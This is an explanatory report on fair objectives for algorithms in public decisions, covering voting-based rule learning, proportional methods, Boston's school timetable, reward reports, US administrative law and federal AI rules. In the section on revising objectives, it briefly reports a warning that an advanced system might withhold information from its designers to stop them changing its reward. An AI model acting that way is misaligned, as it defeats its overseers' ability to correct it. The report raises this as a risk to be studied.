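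They tested the methods on a simulated inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unvisited warehouse may go from normal to risky and then have an incident. Each citizen cares about some of the warehouses, and the researchers set the citizens' penalties on very different scales. In the results below, each citizen's worst possible rule scores 0 and their best scores 1. A lower Gini index and a higher geometric mean are better.

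| Method | Gini, 5 citizens | Geometric mean, 5 citizens | Gini, 10 citizens | Geometric mean, 10 citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Each of the five citizens cared about a different warehouse, and maximising the sum almost ignored one citizen. However, the researchers drew the penalty scales at random and then removed them before measuring fairness. If a citizen with large penalties really had more to lose, favouring that citizen could be right.

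Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of citizens, states and actions will require better algorithms. They also expect that citizens could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under every reasonable voting method with three or more options. They think misreporting would be harder if a program inferred rewards from behaviour. But these methods require each person's full ranking of the possible rules, and behaviour mostly reveals only their favourite.

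### A system trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for in an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of 10 or fewer, depending on the game. Players choose how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among them.

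Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 4 and 4. The fund grows to 27.2 coins, which three familiar principles would divide as follows:

| Principle | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so people tend to stop contributing. Under the third principle, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player did not.

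The training had four steps:

1. Neural networks learned to imitate how earlier players had contributed, using about 4,000 records.
2. The researchers gave these simulated players a voting formula based on pilot votes. It makes a player more likely to vote for the referee who pays more relative to the coins that player started with.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the referee to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian principle, which had won a tournament of hand-written rules.
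4. New people played under the trained referee and voted, and the researchers used their data to improve the simulated players and train again.

The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two referees, then voted for the one they wanted in a last, paid set of rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

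| Rival | Vote for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who maximise their earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained and paid £2 per vote | 62.4% |

The trained rule's narrowest win was against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the result varied widely with how many coins players started with. According to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the trained rule got 64.5 per cent when all players started with equal coins, but only 43.5 per cent when three of them had 2 coins each.

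A system that maximises votes may sacrifice a minority. The rule trained on earnings-maximising players came close to this, because it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player then stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. This minority could protect itself by withholding money that the others needed. A few patients who depend on an expensive treatment have nothing to withhold, and can only protest once the council has adopted a plan. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour majorities, and suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities.

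The game is also far simpler than governing a state. It lasted about half an hour, the participants were online workers in Britain and the United States, and players received the same coins every round regardless of what happened in earlier ones. A follow-up by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, is closer to a sequential public decision. The referee hands out resources from a pool that recovers only if players give some back, so generosity in one round affects what is available later. This system maximised the group's total earnings instead of votes. With human players, it produced a surplus about 150 per cent larger than the best hand-written rule did, with much less inequality.

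Finally, votes depend on what voters understand. These players had tried both rules, but a country can't try two tax systems for years before choosing one. Koster and colleagues note that people might vote differently if they read a description instead. Players rated the trained rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares is about as simple as a rule can be, so their ratings may partly reflect which rule they liked. In the 2025 follow-up, a simplified version of the trained rule that people could explain was more popular than the original.

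Of Arrow's conditions, Democratic AI gives up the complete ranking, because it only looks for a rule that beats a chosen rival. The researchers found no cycles in their tournament. In the council's case, though, a system would recommend schools if trained to beat clinics, roads if trained to beat schools, and clinics if trained to beat roads.

### Proportional influence over many decisions

A fixed decision rule can overrule the same people thousands of times. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) describes a population in which half the people always prefer option A, a third always prefer B, and a sixth always prefer C. If the most popular option wins each time, A wins all six of six decisions. A proportional sequence would choose A three times, B twice, and C once.

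Many public bodies rank cases by a weighted score, and designers who consult several people usually average their weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines stakeholders' answers into one such score for allocating donor hearts. A rule optimised for this score achieves 95 per cent of what was possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American rule. It also does better on nearly all the separate objectives, so its advantage probably does not depend much on the exact weights. When stakeholders disagree strongly, averaging can shut out a minority.

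Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging directions instead. They treat each person's weights as an arrow and choose the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's, which they call the *angular mean*. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose arrows are at an angle of $\phi$ degrees agree about a share $1-\phi/180$ of all pairs of cases. For a 60 per cent majority and a 40 per cent minority, the results are:

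| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average: majority and minority agree with | Angular mean: majority and minority agree with |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 81% and 69% of pairs | 80% and 70% of pairs |
| 150° | 79% and 38% | 67% and 50% |
| 170° | 90% and 16% | 62% and 43% |
| 180° | 100% and 0% | 60% and 40% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption about cases, the angular mean's decisions agree with every group at least in proportion to its size over the long run. The method relaxes Arrow's first condition by assuming that everyone ranks cases by a weighted score, and it also gives up independence.

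The angular mean has a weakness when two groups are completely opposed. Suppose a council scores street schemes on traffic speed and greenery, the majority wants only faster traffic, and the minority wants only slower traffic. The angular mean gives traffic speed a weight of 0.31 and greenery a weight of 0.95, either for or against, though neither group cares about greenery. The minority gets its 40 per cent because the rule is nearly arbitrary from both groups' point of view. Taking turns would give the groups the same shares and be easier to explain.

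In three real datasets, people's weights were similar enough that every method was proportional. When Baharav and colleagues selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average. A voting method that can change its ranking from one batch of cases to the next did better still, but it has no single fixed set of weights to publish.

### A shortlist for elected bodies

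A different approach is to compute several good rules and let people choose. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) do this in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* for the power means described earlier, in which a lower exponent $q$ favours people who are badly off. They look for a *portfolio*, a small set of rules that contains, for every $q$ up to 1, at least one that scores close to the best possible.

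To guarantee 90 per cent of the best score, the program starts with a $q$ so low (about −24 for 12 groups) that the power mean is always within 10 per cent of the minimum. It finds the best rule for that $q$, raises $q$ as far as that rule still guarantees 90 per cent, and then finds the best rule for the new $q$. It repeats these steps until $q$ reaches 1. The bound on the number of rules grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and does not depend on the number of groups.

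In a simulation of disaster aid for 12 neighbourhood clusters, a single rule guaranteed 71 per cent of the best score, two guaranteed 90 per cent and four guaranteed 99.8 per cent. For ARMMAN's calls to mothers, two rules were enough for 98 per cent. Finding the four disaster rules required solving 43 optimisation problems. A quicker method solved only four and reached 92 per cent of the best score.

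Users of the Social Choice Language Model choose a formula, whereas officials with a portfolio can compare results. Kim and colleagues show ARMMAN's staff how three rules would affect mothers of different ages and education levels. A council could publish a similar comparison and hold a vote, which seems better than asking councillors whether $q$ should be −2 or 0.5.

The shortlist still needs scrutiny because it takes the groups and their rewards as given and leaves out rules that would not rank well under any power mean. A vote on three or more rules can also produce a cycle. Limiting the vote to two rules avoids this, but gives whoever draws up the shortlist more power over the result.

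### A 60 per cent majority and a 40 per cent minority

To compare the methods, suppose a council can fund either roads or buses each year. Sixty per cent of residents care only about roads and 40 per cent only about buses. The table shows how many years each method gives to roads in two cases. In the first, a year of buses is worth as much to each bus user as a year of roads is to each driver. In the second, it is worth twice as much.

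| Method | Years for roads, equal stakes | Years for roads, buses worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or a system that wins votes | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count over all rules | 100% | 100% |
| Approval at 90% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Highest sum | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional veto core | 60% | 60% |
| Highest product | 60% | 60% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% | 50% |
| Highest minimum | 50% | 67% |

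The first row assumes that residents vote for whichever plan serves them better. The Borda count protected a minority when there was a compromise plan, but it does not here, because one group's gain is always the other's loss. Quantile fairness and the minimum protect the minority regardless of its size. If only one resident in a hundred used buses, quantile fairness would still give buses half the years, while the veto core would give them one year in a hundred. When people's claims are equally strong, proportional shares seem the most defensible choice. If the bus users have no other way to reach a hospital, their claim is stronger, but the methods that use only rankings cannot take this into account.

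With equal stakes, a portfolio that guarantees 90 per cent of the best score needs only two plans, one that funds roads every year and one that splits the years equally. It can therefore leave out the plan that funds roads in 60 per cent of years, even though that plan is exactly proportional. A council that relied on a portfolio could ask for proportional plans to be added.

Proportional shares also require a decision that the council can divide or repeat, such as whether to fund buses each year. For a single decision, such as whether to build a dam, the council can use a lottery that gives each group a proportional chance of getting its way, but the group that loses the draw gets nothing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a lottery to write a statement on behalf of people who disagree. It treats writing as a sequential decision problem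 and chooses the probabilities of complete texts to maximise the product of participants' expected utilities. If participants split into groups of 60 and 40 per cent, and each group values only its own text, the two texts get probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent.

Most of these methods also require the council to know how many people want each option. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups people with similar values and learns a decision rule for each group, but its tests used simulated people in two artificial problems. On platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on each other's statements, nobody can read every statement, so software increasingly predicts the missing votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) finds that models with similar accuracy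 on individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of support. If a model's errors put the bus users at 30 per cent of residents instead of 40, the veto core would cut their share of the years to 30 per cent.

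## Who sets, checks and revises the objective

A council that finds a fair compromise between road and bus users may still lose the next election. Officials disagree about goals, as citizens do, but officials can also undo each other's decisions, and many public projects take longer than a term of office.

### When the government changes

Suppose a project costs 3 in each of two years and then yields a benefit worth 10 to party A and 2 to party B. Party A is in office in the first year, and there is an election before the second. Leaving out discounting, the possible results are:

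| What happens | Score by A's measure | Score by B's measure |
|---|---|---|
| A starts the project and somebody finishes it | 4 | −4 |
| A starts the project and B cancels it | −3 | −3 |
| Nobody starts the project | 0 | 0 |

If B wins, it compares the remaining cost of 3 with a benefit of 2 and cancels. Both parties are then worse off, by their own measures, than if A had never begun. If A's chance of losing office is $p$, starting is worth

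$$4(1-p) - 3p = 4 - 7p$$

to A, so A should start only if that chance is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

A program that maximised A's objective with a transition model that left out elections would score the project at 4 and always recommend it. Including elections corrects this mistake, but the program may then recommend committing B to the project. In the second year B will consider only the remaining cost, and will finish any project that needs less than 2 more. Suppose A can do most of the work in the first year, which raises the total cost from 6 to 8 but leaves only 1.5 for the second. B would then finish the project, and A would be sure of a score of 2. The normal schedule is worth only 0.5 to A if A has an even chance of losing office. The program would therefore recommend the faster schedule, which wastes 2, leaves B at −6 and protects A's objective from the voters.

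An agency could instead score a long project under each party's objective before starting it, and begin with the parts that both parties would finish.

### Agencies with separate mandates

Two agencies can work against each other even under the same government. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, points out that game theory gives each participant its own reward function, so there is no single total to maximise. Suppose a farming agency and a city water agency each use a program to decide how much to pump from the same underground reservoir. Each scores 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both pump freely. If only one holds back, it scores 0 and the other 4. Whatever the other agency does, pumping freely gives a higher score that year, so two programs that look only one year ahead will both pump freely and score 1 each.

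Patient players can do better if they observe each other and punish breaches, as Cox notes. Here, if each agency responds to a breach by pumping freely from then on, both do better by holding back for any discount factor above one third. But the punishment would fall on farmers and residents. It seems better for a minister or legislature with authority over both agencies to cap the pumping or give both programs the same objective. Someone would then have to decide how much drinking water is worth relative to crops, a decision everyone could avoid while the mandates were separate.

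### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public school district tried to combine several goals in one calculation. Officials stated an objective, computed a good plan and then withdrew the plan. The case is unusually well documented, though it involved a single plan rather than a sequence of decisions.

School start times affect transport costs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote an algorithm to calculate these costs and search for better timetables. The district wanted high schools to start later so that teenagers could sleep later, and it wanted young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to protect pupils with special needs, share good start times fairly among racial groups, and save money.

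Goodman (2019) reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that the district's plan changed 84 per cent of school start times, some by two hours or more. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, the highest share for any of these groups was 39 per cent, among white students. The district expected to save up to $15 million.

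The plan looks less generous when measured by the share of students who start before 8 a.m. Superintendent Tommy Chang told parents that 10 per cent of white students, 31 per cent of Black students and 27 per cent of Latino students did so, WGBH (2017) reported. Under the plan, just under half of elementary school students in every group would have started that early. This would still be an improvement by the Gini index because the groups would be equal, even though all three would have more early starts. Chang could reply that an early start gets young children home in daylight.

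Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. WBUR (2017) reported that parents at one high school with medically fragile pupils asked why it would open so much earlier when the district had promised exceptions for such schools. On 22 December 2017 Chang withdrew the timetable. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the plan would have achieved its academic goal but had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

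Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, first co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the officials' political process, not the algorithm, for what had gone wrong with Boston's school bus schedule. He changed his mind after the researchers showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the district. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* argues that families who were happy with the plan probably paid less attention, and that most people would have preferred it if they had understood what it was optimising.

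Goodman reports that two civil rights groups, the NAACP and a lawyers' organisation, also opposed the plan because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. Their opposition counts against this explanation. She suggests that the district could have given more weight to stability, accepting some loss of equity, and that families needed a way to challenge their own school's result. She also allows that the change might have been unacceptable however well the district explained it.

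Chang's letter supports the point about stability, since disruption to families was not among the stated goals. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, but they could hardly object to a 7:15 start before they knew their school would have one. In a sequential version of the problem, the current timetable would be part of the state, and the objective could include a penalty for each change, as the COVID-19 simulator's objective did for changes in restrictions. The best plan might then have spread the changes over several years.

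The district kept one part of the project, the new bus routes, which most families would barely notice. The routes removed close to 50 buses and saved $3 million to $5 million a year. Staff use the algorithm's routes as a starting point and adjust them by hand, according to Route Fifty (2019).

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes a tool that lets officials explore many good timetables instead of receiving just one. According to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, the researchers cut the calculation from 30 minutes to tens of seconds by using a rougher estimate of bus costs. Officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet and saw the best timetables that met them. They could also see how much each option would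 disrupt existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

San Francisco changed the timetable for all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. In a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, a majority approved. The tool probably helped, but so did a state law requiring later starts. The schools were also about to reopen after a year of online teaching, which meant many families had no settled routine to disrupt.

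### The case against a fixed objective

Boston's officials could have defined their problem as expensive buses, tired teenagers, unequal start times or parents' working hours, and each definition leads to a different best timetable. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked". Their paper *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973) argues that a diverse society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. A designer can accept this and still compute an optimum, as long as everyone understands that it is optimal only for one disputed definition of the problem.

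In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, the political economist Charles Lindblom (1959) doubted that officials could begin by stating their values. He imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy trying to rank full employment, business profits, small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. In practice, he argued, administrators compare the present policy with a few modest alternatives and discover what they value by choosing among them. People who could never agree on a ranking of goals may still agree on a particular change. Officials can also learn from the effects of each small step and have time to correct a mistake.

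Like the earlier advice to revise an incomplete objective often, this works badly when feedback is slow or a single misstep can be disastrous, as Cox points out. Small steps can also miss an improvement that needs several changes at once. Suppose a high school opens at 7:30 and an elementary school at 8:30, and one bus serves both. Swapping the times would let the teenagers sleep later at no extra cost. But if the district moves only one school, both open at the same time and the district needs a second bus. An optimiser would find the swap immediately, but an official who accepts only single changes that look worthwhile might never make it.

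In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) distinguishes Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and finds that the criticism has stood up well. One can accept that criticism and still use an optimiser to suggest larger changes.

Contract theory explains more precisely why objectives have gaps. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. It looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

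Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. Designers can't foresee everything, extra detail takes time and money, and they may not know how to make a program learn some of the things they care about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete reward would have to score every possible response to every possible input.

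People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. If a contract is for peas, a court would assume that both sides meant edible ones. A program that maximises a formula uses only what is in the formula, so somebody has to fill the gaps. Contract theory suggests that the parties plan for this by agreeing to renegotiate when they know more or by letting a third party decide. A transport authority that doesn't know how much a bus lane will hurt local shops could use a provisional weight for a year and then revise it, or ask an independent panel to set the weight once there is evidence.

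Planned revision of the objective creates an incentive to withhold information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an advanced system might do so if it predicts that its designers would use the information to change the reward. An agency or contractor whose budget depends on the present objective already has a similar incentive.

Even so, it seems best to write the objective down and treat it as provisional, which requires records, reviews and somebody with the authority to change it. Henderson and colleagues argue that informal decision-making favours the status quo and is protected from criticism because its reasoning is hidden. Boston's old timetable had also created winners and losers, but it stood for decades and nobody had to publish the goals behind it. When the district stated its goals, parents of medically fragile pupils could point to a broken promise within days.

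### Recording the objective

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system maximises and why, and that its operators update for as long as they use the system. The right-hand column below shows what each of the document's six sections might contain for a program that selects tax returns for audit.

| Section | What it records | Possible entry for tax audits |
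|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and for how long this reward applies | The responsible division and the tax years covered |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Reward: all tax found. Also watch: audit rates by race |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision | How taxpayers can appeal |
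| Implementation | How designers measured and weighted each part of the reward | Whether an unanswered letter counts as an error |
| Evaluation | Tests before and during use, and how far to trust them | Results on randomly chosen returns |
| System maintenance | Review dates, events that trigger an early review, and a log of changes | Review every year, or sooner if the racial gap passes a limit |

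The measures to watch are especially useful when officials care about something but don't want the system to maximise it. The report has to explain why such a measure is left out of the reward and why somebody must monitor it. The IRS pilots described earlier aimed to reduce racial disparity but had no target for it, and a blank entry in this section would have revealed the omission.

The log of changes is the main difference from documents that describe a model at one moment. It records what the operators expected, what happened and what they changed as a result. A new government could use the log to tell a deliberate choice from an accident.

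The worked examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and simulated traffic control, but no government system. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that regulators will eventually use reward reports to certify systems. The proposal is sensible but has not yet been tested in the public sector. The reports' value would also depend on who writes them, because an agency can fully describe a bad weight in its objective and still keep it.

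### Giving reasons to a court

US federal agencies already have a legal duty to explain many of their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering a rule for airbags alone. An agency must connect the facts it found to its choice and must not ignore an important aspect of the problem.

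A high score on a formula is a weak reason for an action by itself. It shows that the action is best under the formula, but it doesn't explain why the formula has those terms and weights. If the formula omits something important, the agency may have failed to consider a factor the law required. The agency also can't defend the action in court with a better reason it thinks of later, because courts since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) have judged agencies by the reasons they gave when they acted. A dated record of the objective is therefore valuable to the agency as well as its critics.

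The duty allows a new government to change policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency may have to explain more if people have relied on the old policy. Party B could therefore lawfully cancel A's project, but it would have to acknowledge the change and give its reasons.

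Much of the work that suits sequential algorithms falls outside this protection. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) held that courts will usually not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Someone who sued to make the IRS audit hidden business income instead of tax credits would probably fail.

### Review triggers and human override

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, publish information on how well their systems meet programme objectives, and prepare contingency plans. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examine in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* how far experts can check such requirements. They find that once an agency has chosen a measure, it is fairly easy to raise an alarm when the measure crosses a threshold. It is harder to choose measures that will catch an unexpected harm, and people can game the measures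 they know about.

Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. If an agency tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per quarter, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter. To bring that back to 5 per cent, it would have to cut the chance for each measure to about 0.26 per cent, and it would then miss more real problems. It would be sensible to reserve automatic suspension for a few serious harms and let other alarms prompt an investigation.

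Human override can catch faults that no measure covers, such as a bus route that needs an impossible U-turn. Boston's route staff can do this because they know the streets and see every route, not only the top of a ranked list. But an official with 480 recommendations to check in an eight-hour day has only one minute for each. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If staff can't check everything, they could check a random sample thoroughly and record the reason for each override. Frequent overrides for the same reason would suggest that the objective lacks a term.

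### Plans that work under many assumptions

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems where people agree neither on the probabilities nor on a single measure of success. It works roughly as follows:

1. Officials and other interested parties list possible plans, the main uncertainties and the results they care about.
2. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios.
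3. Analysts look for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. They change the plan, often by adding a step to take if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall. The table shows construction costs plus flood damage, so lower is better:

| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest excess over the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
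| Low wall | 2 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| High wall | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Low wall, raised if the sea passes a marker | 3 | 7 | 10 | 2 |

If the three scenarios have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, at 4.7 against 4.9 for the wall that can be raised. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the wall that can be raised has a lower expected cost than the low wall, at 5.6 against 6.5. Worst-case control would pick the high wall. The wall that can be raised is not the cheapest in any scenario, but it never costs more than 2 above the cheapest, so experts who disagree about the sea could all accept it.

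The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach with RAND in a 2012 study of water supply in the Colorado River basin. It suits large decisions that people have time to discuss, and it would be far too slow for choosing individual tax returns to audit. A tax authority could still use it to choose an objective by training a few audit rules on different objectives and comparing their revenue, cost and racial gap under different assumptions about taxpayers.

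Somebody still has to choose the scenarios, the measures and how much failure is acceptable. The sea wall also depends on a later council being willing to pay to raise it when the sea passes the marker. If that council might refuse, the scenarios should include a refusal.

### Government rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OMB issued a memorandum that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, possible harms, costs and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the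 system, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. A senior official can waive a requirement, but must justify the waiver in writing and renew it yearly.

These rules include several of the instruments above, but they do not require an assessment to include the formula, its weights or the alternatives that the agency rejected. OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The requirements might therefore not cover a hand-written score for ranking inspections, although they would cover a model trained to predict the same score.

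Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published updated inventories.

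Relabelling can be correct, and the Department of Energy's two cases were general-purpose Microsoft assistants. But it is also the easiest way to comply, so someone independent should check the label. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later found that the agency needed better classifications and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

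OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used as a "principal basis" for screening job applicants. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside this category, as FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But such a tool can determine which applicants an official looks at closely.

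Public scrutiny also depends on what agencies disclose. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal standards in force. Some agencies have withdrawn systems since OMB issued its rules, so the rules probably have some effect. But FedScoop's account of the deadline includes no case of an agency changing what a system maximises.
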